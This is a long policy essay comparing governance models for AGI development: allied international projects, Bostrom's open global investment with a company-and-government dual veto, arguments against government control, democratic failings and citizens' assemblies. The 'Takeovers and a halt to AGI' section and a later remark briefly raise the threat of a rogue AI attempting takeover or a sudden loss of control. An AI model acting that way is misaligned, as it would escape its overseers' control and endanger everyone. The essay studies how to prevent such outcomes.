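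The allies accepted these terms because they were temporary. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40 percent and began to move management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. MacAskill's proposed treaty would likewise be temporary, giving way to a permanent one within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

The same bargain might not work for AGI, though. In the 1960s everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States knew it would eventually have to share power. The Intelsat report concedes that if AGI instead increased the American lead, the United States would have less reason to give anything up. A government that already controlled most decisions and half the computers might refuse to renegotiate.

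AGI would also matter more to the military than satellites did, so the US might be less willing to share it. Governments developed much of the early satellite technology, and the US government controlled every launcher, whereas companies now own most AI chips and employ most of the researchers. The US didn't need its allies' technology to build satellites, but it does need Dutch and Taiwanese firms to make advanced chips. That gives the allies more bargaining power, though it may slow negotiations.

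Intelsat's success shows that countries can share a valuable technology on unequal terms. It is much weaker evidence that a joint AI project would be safer, since a communications satellite can't resist being switched off, and Intelsat's members never had to decide whether to stop building something profitable because it might kill them.

### Belfield's partnership and Brundage's "CERN for AI"

Belfield ranks his allied partnership against private and national projects on seven criteria. In the table, 1 is best.

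| Criterion | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people can accept it as fair, and it shares the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe from catastrophic accidents | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial: avoids a harmful race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful: avoids instability and war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse by the developer | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

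The allied project comes first on five criteria, but we shouldn't simply count them, because the criteria of racing and war overlap, and both rankings depend on the allies having so large a lead that they wouldn't need to hurry. Belfield argues that rivals would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because an American president would struggle to win allied support for one in secret. The project could also share edited safety tests with rivals. But he would exclude China and keep the best chips from it, and he admits that adversaries could feel threatened.

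The partnership would begin with a pilot and grow every year or two if it went well. The allies would arrange for chipmakers to sell the partnership the most advanced chips first, and perhaps eventually to sell them to nobody else, but would not ban outside projects. Private developers could take part or work with older chips. All the computers would be in the United States, under American security, so the allies would have less physical control than in MacAskill's plan. Their right to leave would give them leverage over the United States only if the project still needed their money, researchers or chips.

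In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory whose member countries share equipment that none could easily afford alone. This civilian project would start with a few countries and companies and might eventually include everyone. The members would first build chips and data centres secure enough to resist the most capable spies. Next they would work on safety and agree on the conditions for building more powerful systems. Only then would they pool their resources to build AI far beyond human intelligence, and finally they would distribute the benefits around the world.

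This order differs from that of MacAskill, who would ideally start the larger training runs fairly soon. Brundage's order seems safer, because a joint project that pools everyone's best methods before it is secure would be an unusually good target for thieves. But companies would keep improving their own models in the meantime. If those models developed dangerous abilities before the project finished its safety work, Brundage's order would have achieved little.

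Brundage suggests that members could join gradually. One company might contribute 1 percent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 percent. Members could also make promises that take effect only once enough others have joined. He wants governments and the public to help decide how much risk the project may take, and suggests choosing some decision-makers by lot. That would give citizens a direct say, which the other two plans largely lack. He admits that he doesn't know what to do about military AI, and that the project might fail as the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy did.

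### Bureaucracy, leaks and exclusion

One objection is that governments acting together would be slow. To address this, MacAskill would give the allies influence over only a few decisions and let the United States run everything else, according to Forethought's summary in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026). This would probably make the project faster, but each decision removed from the allies also removes a check on the United States. Belfield thinks that having to explain plans to partners would improve decisions, because officials couldn't just follow orders in secret. But he acknowledges that one of his models, the F-35 fighter programme, is notorious for delays and overspending. Brundage asks whether his own project would become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy and answers, "It could be!" He would leave to companies whatever they do better, and would plan in advance how to close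 the project if it failed.

Adding members would also give spies more opportunities. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, the German-born British physicist who passed the Manhattan Project's secrets to the Soviet Union, but argues that the US already shares very sensitive intelligence with close allies and could demand equally strict security for a joint project. That might involve background checks, travel restrictions and windowless offices, which would slow research and drive some people away. MacAskill thinks good researchers would accept such conditions more readily for an international project than for a purely American one. Brundage suggests dividing the technical secrets so that no one person could leak them all, though he worries that too much secrecy would make outsiders distrust the project. None of this shows that a joint project could keep secrets as well as a national one, and Belfield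 doesn't claim that it could.

The hardest objection to answer is that most of humanity would have little or no say. MacAskill agrees that his choice of founders is unrepresentative and unjust, but believes it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from deciding everything. He would give the rest of the world a small share of the profits. A country with a tenth of the world's people would receive 0.5 percent of the shares based on its population and about 0.03 percent from the part divided equally among nearly 200 countries. The United States, with less than half as many people, would have 52 percent.

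Excluding China is also a safety problem, because China could build a rival project. Belfield thinks including an adversary would create an unacceptable risk of espionage. MacAskill would let China buy shares and vote but not be a founder, so it could not outvote the United States on anything. Brundage hopes both China and the United States might take part if the early work on security were open and successful, and says the question must be settled fairly soon. If China stayed out and kept pace, the coalition would lose the extra time that was supposed to make it safer.

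## The case for private companies under law

Under Bostrom's open global investment model, governments would leave AI development with companies, regulate them strictly and let people all over the world buy their shares. Bostrom offers the model for comparison with other plans and is not confident that it is the best one. He thinks the present arrangement is already close to it. Adopting it would mostly mean strengthening what exists and refusing to nationalise the companies.

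### How open global investment would work

In Bostrom's main example, an American company sells shares to individuals, pension funds, charities and governments around the world. Even rival states may buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent each. Shares with extra votes could go to founders and to citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, which would give governments a reason to accept the framework. The board would meet more often than most boards and have its own resources for internal oversight. The company might be a public benefit corporation, an American legal form that gives directors more freedom to put a stated public purpose ahead of profit.

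The government would set safety standards, and it could ban a product or stop work on stronger models until the company met them. In return, it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or force foreigners to sell their shares. The company would also keep some data centres abroad, and perhaps copies of its model weights, so that no single government could seize everything, although this would give thieves more places to target.

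Bostrom doesn't say whether there should be one such company or several. If there were only one, the government might subsidise it, restrict its rivals' access to chips and let it buy those rivals. That company would look much like a government-run project with outside investors, whereas several companies would look much like today's industry. He also leaves out the details of the safety rules, which is a large gap because two countries could both adopt the model and differ greatly in how safe their companies were.

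The American arms industry shows how closely a government can control companies it doesn't own. Shareholders own Lockheed Martin and Boeing, but the government is the main buyer of their weapons, issues their security clearances, limits what they may share with foreigners and stations its employees at their plants. Inspectors inside AI companies could give the government much of the access that makes a government-run project attractive. Bostrom thinks such close contact may be necessary anyway, because AI could advance faster than officials can write rules. A pause in development would still cost companies income, but the government could compensate them.

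### Two vetoes instead of one

Under Bostrom's dual veto, a dangerous step needs the company's approval as well as the government's, whereas in a government-run project the government's is enough. Suppose that each decision-maker would wrongly approve a dangerous model 20 percent of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. **These figures are invented.**

| Arrangement | Whose mistake lets the model through | Chance |
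|---|---|---|
| Government-run project | The government's | 20% |
| One company under law | The company's and the government's | 4% |
| Five companies under law | The government's and at least one company's | 13% |

With five companies, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or 67 percent. If the government fails to block it a fifth of the time, the chance that both vetoes fail is about 13 percent. This assumes that all five companies face the same choice and that the government treats them alike. Bostrom similarly argues that if one company gives up a profitable but harmful product, another may sell it instead. The dual veto therefore works best with one company or very few.

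A second veto also works less well if the regulator and the company tend to make the same mistakes, and it would add nothing if they always did. A regulator that relies on a company's own tests will tend to miss what the company missed.

A government-run project could have a second veto too, such as the independent board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes. But a company has its own money and lawyers and can take the government to court, so it might be better able to resist the government than a board inside it would be. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), a guide for investors, lists an August 2026 judgment in which a federal court in California found that a Pentagon supply-chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation.

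### Whether investors could trust the promise

Bostrom wants to rely on property law because courts have long tested it, whereas a new international body's rules would be untested. He also doubts that the United States keeps its agreements with other countries when the stakes are high. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war, but Congress ended it in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Even when the Senate has ratified a treaty, American courts follow a later act of Congress that conflicts with it. Property has stronger protection, because the Constitution requires due process and just compensation when the government takes it, and foreign shareholders can sue.

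Compensation, however, protects investors' money but not their votes, as one of Bostrom's own examples shows. The United States guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux in an 1868 treaty, then seized the land after prospectors found gold. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land back. A government that bought an AGI company at a fair price would comply with the Constitution and still abolish the dual veto.

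Foreign shareholders would also have the least protection during a national security crisis. Bostrom notes that emergency laws have allowed the US government to freeze or seize foreign assets in such crises. A Chinese fund might therefore lose its shares in the kind of crisis that foreign shareholding was meant to prevent.

*Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a summary of the debate, reports the objection that China tightly controls its companies and that even the US may be unable to make a credible promise. Bostrom replies that this affects whether anyone will adopt the model, not whether it would be desirable, and that demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the country. The first reply doesn't help much, since a government choosing a policy has to consider how it might fail. The comparison with bonds is also imprecise, because a government that defaults on its debts will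 find it harder to borrow, while one that seizes an AGI company might gain enough power to disregard the loss of investors' trust.

Recent events support the sceptics. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) criticises the Trump administration for converting grants already promised to Intel into a stake of about 10 percent and for obtaining a golden share in U.S. Steel. Trump has also said it "would be a beautiful thing" for the government to take stakes in AI companies, according to Bloomberg's *Government AI is a terrible idea*. Bostrom's host government would have to renounce measures like Sanders's plan to take half of AI companies' shares through a tax.

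Bostrom's best answer to the threat of confiscation is to give powerful people a personal reason to protect the company. Politicians and wealthy families who owned shares would oppose it, and the company could pay lobbyists to do the same. But these defences would also work against safety rules, so strengthening them may make it harder for the government to use its own veto. For example, an order to stop training for a year would cut the share price, so a senator with a large holding would have as much reason to fight it as to fight nationalisation.

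### What could start now, and what rivals would gain

Companies, stock exchanges and company law already exist, so this model would be quick to set up. Algon estimates that setting it up would take months, compared with years for a national or international project.

When Bostrom wrote in 2025, several leading developers had chosen not to list their shares. They could raise enough money privately, and they had reason to avoid the disclosure rules, public scrutiny, whistleblower protections and lawsuits that come with a listing. These burdens also help outsiders learn about a company's risks. Anthropic's prospectus, for instance, warned that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Bostrom suggests that companies could avoid some of these burdens through exemptions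 from American rules, or by listing in the Cayman Islands or Bermuda. Either route would also make it harder for outsiders to check a company.

A foreign government with shares in an AI company would profit from the company's success and have some say in its decisions. Bostrom hopes this would make rivals a little less inclined to race, but doesn't expect it to persuade them to give up their own projects today. The United States could still refuse to export its most capable AI, and dividends would not remove China's fear of depending on it.

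### Owning shares and controlling the company

Bostrom also argues that worldwide shareholding would spread influence more evenly (a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92) than an American government project would (about 0.96). His estimate for shareholding starts with the coefficient for world wealth, 0.889, and raises it because shares are more concentrated than other wealth. In the United States, the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of publicly traded shares but about 35 percent of all wealth. He adds that taxes on the company's profits would spread the money further.

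These figures show who would get the profits more than who would make the decisions. If 1 percent of shares carried 1,000 votes each, as founders' shares do in Bostrom's illustration, and the rest carried one each, that 1 percent would hold about 91 percent of the votes (1,000 of every 1,099). Bostrom says votes should ideally be widely spread, but the model doesn't guarantee it.

The Gini coefficient can also measure how unequally votes are distributed. If a tiny group holds a fraction *s* of the votes, and the rest are spread with a coefficient of *g*, the overall coefficient is 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *g*). With *g* at 0.91, in the middle of Bostrom's range, the company is more unequal than his American project once the group holds more than about 53 percent of the votes. If the group holds 91 percent, the overall coefficient is about 0.99.

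When Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, for example, the company and its founders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and buyers from New York to Tokyo competed for them (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz, *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut*). Each ordinary share carries one vote, but together they have only 49.9 percent of the votes on general matters (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*). The seven founders control the other 50.1 percent through one special share. Each founder has one vote on how to use that share, so any four of them could decide.

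The founders own only about 10 percent of the company, The Paypers reports. Their special voting rights don't depend on the size of their stake, and new shares cannot dilute those rights, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. Each founder also has 1.6 percent of the votes through ordinary shares, according to a second article in Financial Express, which brings the seven founders' combined share of the votes to about 61 percent. By the formula above, the coefficient for votes would be between 0.96 and 0.97, about the same as for Bostrom's American project, even if the remaining votes were spread as widely as he thinks shares are.

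A separate trust elects and removes most of Anthropic's directors. It is meant to have five independent trustees with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust might make the company more careful than ordinary shareholders would, but it gives the public no more control.

Bostrom idealises the American project too. A president and a few officials would run it, not hundreds of millions of equal citizens, so control would be extremely unequal under either arrangement. It matters more who can remove the people in charge. Americans can vote out a president, but Anthropic's other shareholders cannot outvote its founders. The US government would also keep its veto over the company, so Americans would have the most influence in both cases.

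### Whether shareholders would pay for safety

If shareholding were worldwide, the owners of the hypothetical $1 trillion company might accept the $20 billion safety measure they had refused. People with savings in many companies would lose far more in a catastrophe than their AI shares. The measure lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, so shareholders would break even if they bore 4 percent of the $50 trillion damage, or $2 trillion. If they bore 10 percent, the measure would reduce their expected losses by $50 billion. Bostrom similarly expects AGI to affect shareholders' lives so much that they would care about more than profit.

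This is a good argument for spreading shares widely, but only if the votes are spread too. A founder with most of the votes and most of their wealth in one company would have different interests. Small shareholders would also have little reason to study the risks, since one person's votes would rarely change anything.

One reader told Bostrom that the profit motive corrupts people inside companies, citing tobacco and fossil fuels. Bostrom replied that officials and the heads of charities also abuse their positions, and that critics need to show why companies are worse. Companies may be worse because their income depends on selling their product, while a civil servant's salary usually doesn't. That difference would matter less in a government project whose leaders were ordered to win a race.

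The software engineer Wei Dai objected that the private-company model would make founders and early investors enormously rich for increasing the risk to everyone else. He says he turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion because he didn't want to contribute to the danger. Bostrom answered that these people had followed the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. He would accept higher taxes on the very largest fortunes, but not rates near 100 percent. Such taxes would reduce some of the unfairness, but starting a risky company would still be profitable.

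### Thierer's case against government control

Adam Thierer argues from a broader distrust of government. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), he opposes partial state ownership as well as full nationalisation. He thinks competing firms find better products by trial and error. Officials, in his view, would choose which firms to favour and then protect them, so companies would work harder at pleasing politicians than at improving their models. He also expects that under government control the United States would lose its technological lead and officials would use their influence over AI to censor what people can learn.

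His examples show that these fears are reasonable. The Trump administration used its special rights over U.S. Steel to stop the company closing an unprofitable plant. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission threatened broadcasters' licences because he was angry about their coverage. Officials with power over AI companies might also use it for purposes unrelated to safety. But the chairman could make his threats without the government owning the broadcasters.

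The same problem affects Thierer's main historical example, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled the routes and prices of American airlines. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter appointed to reform the board, found that the industry had captured it so thoroughly that he helped to abolish it. Those airlines were private companies under law, so the example counts against a powerful AI regulator as much as against nationalisation. Thierer does oppose extensive licensing and review, but Bostrom's plan needs a government that can stop a company, because without one only the company would have a veto.

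Most of the drawbacks in the R Street Institute essay are economic. Slower innovation is a loss if AI is an ordinary technology, but it might be an advantage if the next models are hard to control. Thierer's argument about power is more relevant to safety. He argues that when people can choose among many models, no single owner can control what everyone hears. He also notes that calls for nationalisation revived after Anthropic said its Mythos model was too powerful for immediate public release, a case in which the company itself chose to hold a model back.

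### Whether competition makes AI safer

Competition might also improve safety directly. Once a company releases a model, its rivals have the skill to find the model's faults and a commercial reason to publicise them. Banks and hospitals can switch to a more reliable product, and employees worried about safety can move to a more careful developer. Under a government monopoly, no equally capable competitor could show that a safer design was possible.

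Market pressure works best on faults that customers notice. A bank will drop a model that leaks its clients' details, but it has less reason to pay extra for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people. Rivals can't easily test a model that its developer uses only internally. A company that spends longer on its own tests may also lose customers.

Bostrom thinks the value of competition depends on what AGI is like. If AGI resembles earlier technologies, competition should bring faster progress and lower prices. If a misaligned superintelligence is a serious danger, the leading developer may need to pause, which it could not do with rivals close behind. A government could get some of both benefits by setting a minimum standard for all companies and letting them compete to exceed it. Careful companies would then not lose customers to careless ones in the same country.

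### Takeovers and a halt to AGI

Several readers complained that open global investment does little to stop an AI from trying to take over the world, or a company from using one to do so. Bostrom concedes that it doesn't particularly address rogue AI, but says other ways of governing AGI development have the same problem. If a company tried to seize power, he expects the government to be watching it closely. He adds that people in a government laboratory might try the same thing, and thinks having two vetoes might help, though he calls the issue complicated.

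These replies show that the alternatives have similar weaknesses, not that companies would be safer. Algon, drawing partly on Bostrom's views, rates the ability to enforce safety standards as low under the present arrangement, medium under open global investment, and medium to high in a national or international project. These ratings are only judgements, but they suggest that even a sympathetic reader could see an advantage in public control.

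Another reader wanted governments to stop AGI development altogether until someone could show that it was safe. Bostrom agreed that anyone who wants a complete stop should choose a different plan. He thinks developers are more likely to align AI than governments are to shut it down.

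## Whether democratic control brings in the flaws of democracy

Elected governments often decide badly, and public control would give them more power over AI. One objection to it runs like this:

1. Democracies make bad decisions in familiar ways.
2. Those failings matter most when a danger is rare, technical and slow to appear, as an AI catastrophe might be.
3. An AI developer under democratic control would inherit them.

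Some people conclude from the flaws of democracy that democratic control would be more dangerous than private control. This follows only if the people who would otherwise be in charge would make better decisions. The same flaws also count against private development under law, because the same voters and politicians would choose the rules. A government too careless to run an AI project would probably regulate one poorly too, although the company could still refuse to do something the government allowed.

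### Voters with little reason to learn

The economist Anthony Downs explained in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) why sensible people may know little about politics. Suppose, with invented figures, that the better candidate is worth $10,000 to a voter whose ballot has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Studying hard enough to choose correctly is then worth a tenth of a cent to that voter. Voters who care about other people have more reason to study, because if the better candidate is worth $10,000 to each of 300 million citizens, the same ballot is worth $300,000 to the country. Even so, most people have jobs and families, which leave them limited time to study a subject as hard as AI safety.

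Another economist, Bryan Caplan, argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters also share mistakes, such as underrating the benefits of trade. Unlike random errors, shared ones don't tend to cancel out in a large electorate. Caplan thinks people indulge false beliefs about politics because a foolish vote does them almost no harm, whereas a foolish purchase wastes their money, so he would leave more decisions to markets. This reasoning is weak for AI catastrophes, because a company also bears only part of the harm from its mistakes.

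The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that citizens have a right to competent decisions, and he considers giving more political power to people who know more. Applied to AI, his argument supports control by an independent agency of experts at least as well as it supports control by private companies, whose experts work for a party with a stake in the decisions.

The mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that a crowd of mediocre judges can be much better, or much worse, than any one of them. Suppose 101 people vote on whether a model is safe, and each has a probability *p* of being right. The majority is right if at least 51 of them are, so its chance is the sum of C(101, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>101 − *k*</sup> for every *k* from 51 to 101, where C(101, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people from 101. **The accuracies in the table are invented.**

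| Who votes | Chance that each is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 101 independent voters | 55% | 84% |
| 101 independent voters | 45% | 16% |
| 101 voters in three similar blocs, each copying one news source | 55% | 57% |
| 9 independent directors | 55% | 62% |
| 9 independent directors | 70% | 90% |

As the number of independent voters grows, the majority becomes almost certain to be right if *p* is above one half, and almost certain to be wrong if it is below. Voters are independent if one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. People who watch the same broadcaster or follow the same party aren't independent, which is why the three blocs do little better than a single voter. Directors who all rely on the chief executive's account aren't independent either. If nine directors with 70 percent accuracy made exactly the same mistakes, the board would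 be right 70 percent of the time, less often than the 101 independent voters.

Nobody knows whether the average voter is more likely to be right than wrong on a question about AI safety. But voters would rarely face such a question directly. They choose politicians, who appoint officials, who hire specialists. Voters need to judge whether those people are honest and competent, and they can do that without understanding how a model works, provided they hear about failures.

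### Relief after disasters, little preparation before them

The best-known evidence that elections discourage prevention comes from American disaster spending. Healy and Malhotra found in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) that voters reward the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for the next one.

They compared federal spending, disaster damage and votes by county in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each year. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person over the three years before an election increased the incumbent party's vote share in that county by about 0.77 percentage points. On average, the party gained one extra vote for about every $27,000 of relief. Spending on preparation, such as flood defences and emergency planning, had no measurable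 effect on votes.

Preparation did reduce damage, though. Healy and Malhotra estimated that raising preparation spending by 1 percent over two election cycles, or about $6.7 million, prevented roughly $49.4 million of damage in the following cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Including later savings, discounted for interest and for the wear on things like levees, each dollar prevented about $15 of damage. These are average returns, and further projects might do less good. But from 1985 to 2004 the government spent about $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly sixteen times the $195 million it spent on preparation.

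Despite the paper's title, its tests suggest that shortsightedness is probably not the cause. If voters remembered only recent events, spending in the last year before an election should have had a larger effect than spending over three years, and it didn't. Voters responded only to relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and not to relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris.

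This is discouraging for AI safety, because nobody receives a cheque when a disaster is prevented. But voters who got used to yearly payments from Sanders's fund might vote against a government that reduced them by pausing AI development.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do want prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent would put prevention before relief, while 20 percent would do the reverse. Prevention remained more popular after people had read arguments for both. Majorities of Trump voters and of people with little trust in government also preferred prevention. The researchers surveyed another 2,104 adults in 2023 to check whether the result depended on the Covid pandemic, and again found strong support. They also found that real ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other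 measures.

They suspect that voters fail to reward prevention because they rarely hear about it, whereas relief follows disasters that fill the news. Politicians may also misread the public. According to 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about disaster relief than preparedness. The surveys are limited because neither used a random sample, and respondents who read about an imaginary governor's spending knew more than most real voters do.

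The studies are compatible, since voters can want prevention without noticing who provides it. If that is the case, a government will have more reason to spend on AI safety when an independent body publishes what the spending achieved. A government running a secret national project would not have this added incentive.

### Leaders' own aims and changes of government

Politicians also use public money to help themselves. In Healy and Malhotra's data, counties received on average 1.8 percent more disaster relief for each additional percentage point of the vote they had given the president's party. Spending on disaster preparation, which won no votes, showed no such pattern. A government-run AI project would give politicians many more favours to hand out, including contracts, jobs and early access to models. A leader could also rush a release to announce it before an election. One with worse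 intentions could use the models to stay in office.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that modern democracies have always combined equal votes with great private wealth, so they are working as usual when they fail to hold economic power to account. The essay concludes that "if democracy is the answer, you've asked the wrong question". If the owners of AI companies already have enough influence over elected governments to avoid being held to account, a formal transfer of control might change little. That is a reason to limit the owners' influence on politics, or to choose decision-makers they cannot fund, but hardly a reason to leave the owners in charge.

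Elections can also undo safety policies quickly. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Among other things, it required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

A law would have been harder to repeal, because Congress would have had to vote. Still, a restriction lasts only if it survives every change of government. If a restriction had an 80 percent chance of surviving each election (an invented figure), its chance of still being in force after three elections would be 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or about 51 percent. But a single careless government could publish a model's weights, and later governments could not take the copies back.

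### Do companies decide better?

Companies have a clear advantage in knowledge. Their leaders work with the models every day, and their engineers understand them better than most officials do. Governments can hire such people, although civil-service pay makes it difficult. But ordinary shareholders have as little reason to study the risks as voters do.

Companies have less of an advantage over governments in planning for the long term. A politician may think no further than the next election, but a company may fear that a rival will release a better model within months. Founders who control most of the votes, as Anthropic's do, can ignore both elections and impatient investors, but that freedom would help only if they used it to be careful. Founders and directors also have their own interests, since many own shares that could lose value if extra tests delayed a product.

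Companies also reverse themselves. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within days. Landemore and Tasioulas, in *We need to democratize AI*, note that four board members made the decision and explained it only vaguely. They take no position on whether the dismissal was right. They think the board gave way so easily because it lacked legitimacy, the recognised authority to give binding orders. They also argue that concentrated power allows fast decisions but makes foolish ones more likely.

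So private developers have an advantage in technical knowledge but not, in general, in judgement. Democracies also have ways to correct some of their failings. Voters can remove leaders who misuse a project if they find out about it, and a free press helps them do so. Courts can stop officials who break the law, as a federal court did when the Pentagon retaliated against Anthropic. But no court would have saved Executive Order 14110, because a president may lawfully revoke an earlier president's order. Elections and courts also do little to make governments plan further ahead. For that, a legislature would need something like long fixed terms for regulators or a supermajority rule for weakening safety standards.

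Most of these remedies work only after something has gone wrong, so they suit harms that grow slowly and in public, such as political favouritism or the abuse of surveillance. A sudden loss of control of an AI system might leave nobody able to hold the next election. Preventing that depends on someone being able to stop a training run beforehand, and a badly designed democratic project could lack such a person just as a company could.

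### Assemblies instead of elections

Landemore and Tasioulas propose making AI companies answer to citizens' assemblies rather than handing them to politicians, because they consider government regulation slow and bureaucratic. Assemblies would avoid some of the faults of elections. A member with one vote among a hundred has far more reason to study the issues than a voter among a hundred million, and members don't need donors or reelection. If the evidence raised each member's accuracy from 45 to 55 percent, the majority's chance of being right would rise from 16 to 84 percent by Condorcet's formula.

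That result depends on members judging independently, which is hard when they all read the same briefing papers and hear the same experts. Whoever chooses the experts could lead the whole assembly into the same mistake. An assembly also takes time to meet, so it could not quickly decide whether to shut down a model that was behaving strangely. It would be better at setting standing rules, such as how much risk a developer may take and what evidence it must produce before a release.

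Assemblies also differ in how much authority they have. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale called the Democracy Levels, which measures how much power a company, regulator or other authority has handed to a democratic process.

| Level | Effect of the citizens' decision |
|---|---|
| L0 | None, because the authority decides alone |
| L1 | It informs the authority, which chooses when to ask and how to interpret the answer |
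| L2 | It takes effect unless the authority changes or vetoes it under rules fixed in advance |
| L3 | It binds the authority, as long as it is feasible and lawful |
| L4 | It is binding, and a set event, such as a plan to deploy a new model, starts the process automatically |
| L5 | Citizens also control when and how such processes take place |

An organisation can be at different levels for different decisions. It might give citizens a binding vote on a model's rules of conduct but only ask their opinion about its release. Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend the highest level for every decision, because a binding vote by badly informed or easily manipulated people could be dangerous. They think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision has serious effects on outsiders who cannot easily avoid them. Releasing a model that might cause a catastrophe is clearly such a decision.

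They argue against leaving the matter to governments because companies have better information, can act faster than legislators and often operate across borders, and because some governments are not very democratic themselves. These are good reasons to start inside companies, but a company that can withdraw its promise has not given up much power. An assembly's veto would probably be secure only if a law or an enforceable contract protected it.

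### What the public-input trials changed

AI companies have consulted the public, mostly at L1. For its Collective Constitutional AI project, Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and judge principles for an AI system. Anthropic removed duplicates, adjusted the wording and trained a research model on the result. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause in training a model it released. Meta's Community Forums on AI also aim to be representative, but they only inform the company's policies and products.

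Meta has given more power to its Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual social media posts are binding. Ovadya and colleagues place those rulings at L4. But Meta did not design the board to represent the public, and the board's broader policy advice is not binding. Meta therefore gave more authority to a panel of outsiders than to its users' representatives, and even that panel does not rule on the training of AI models.

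OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to test ways of finding out how people wanted AI to behave. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, complains that the teams' work was purely advisory and had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about releasing models. It also criticises the Anthropic project, whose participants proposed principles such as "AI should be more convenient". The institute thinks such answers show that the organisers told people too little about the task and what language models can do. It cites the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, who thinks efforts to democratise AI use resources that would be better spent making ordinary government agencies more democratic.

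Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control. A company that asks for input still chooses the questions, and it is unlikely to ask whether it should build AGI, which they define as a system at least as good as the median person at every cognitive task. They think the public should first decide whether to build it at all, as countries have done with human cloning. Otherwise, they expect investors with tens of billions of dollars at stake to set the agenda, whatever a company's legal form. If the public did want AGI, Lazar and Pascal would add close democratic oversight and a strong public developer alongside the private ones.

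By this test, the OpenAI and Anthropic trials and Meta's forums only gathered public input. They changed the wording of some rules, but none of them let citizens stop a training run or a release. They show that ordinary people can help write principles for a chatbot, but they provide almost no evidence about how an assembly would handle a model that might be dangerous.

Even a powerful assembly would form its opinions in a society full of AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) warns that more direct democracy might not serve citizens better in the long run, because the state would become more vulnerable to "cultural misalignment". If AI systems shaped what people read and believed, citizens could lose influence over their own preferences even if they kept all their formal votes. Elected governments and shareholders would face the same problem.

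### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans say AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, 63 percent of adults said it was advancing too quickly, 19 percent said the pace was about right, 2 percent said it was too slow and about 16 percent were not sure, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The news agency AP and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults in late September, and 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). In the same poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said so about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is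 developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

The answers depend on the choice that pollsters offer:

- Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 to choose between a careful approach that manages the risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten preferred care, as Balara (2025) reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.
- CBS News and YouGov asked 2,051 adults in September 2026. Most wanted to slow AI down, and very few wanted to stop it completely, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).
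- In a 2025 poll, 64 percent of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe, and 73 percent wanted "slow, heavily regulated" development. Only 5 percent wanted it "as quickly as possible". These figures come from Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, and the institute campaigns for strict limits.

The CBS and Future of Life Institute results don't necessarily conflict, because one question was about stopping AI altogether and the other was about pausing only its most advanced forms. The CBS answers do conflict with each other, because a country can't easily slow down and stay ahead unless its rival slows down too. A government could cite either the public's wish to slow down or its wish to stay ahead to justify its policy.

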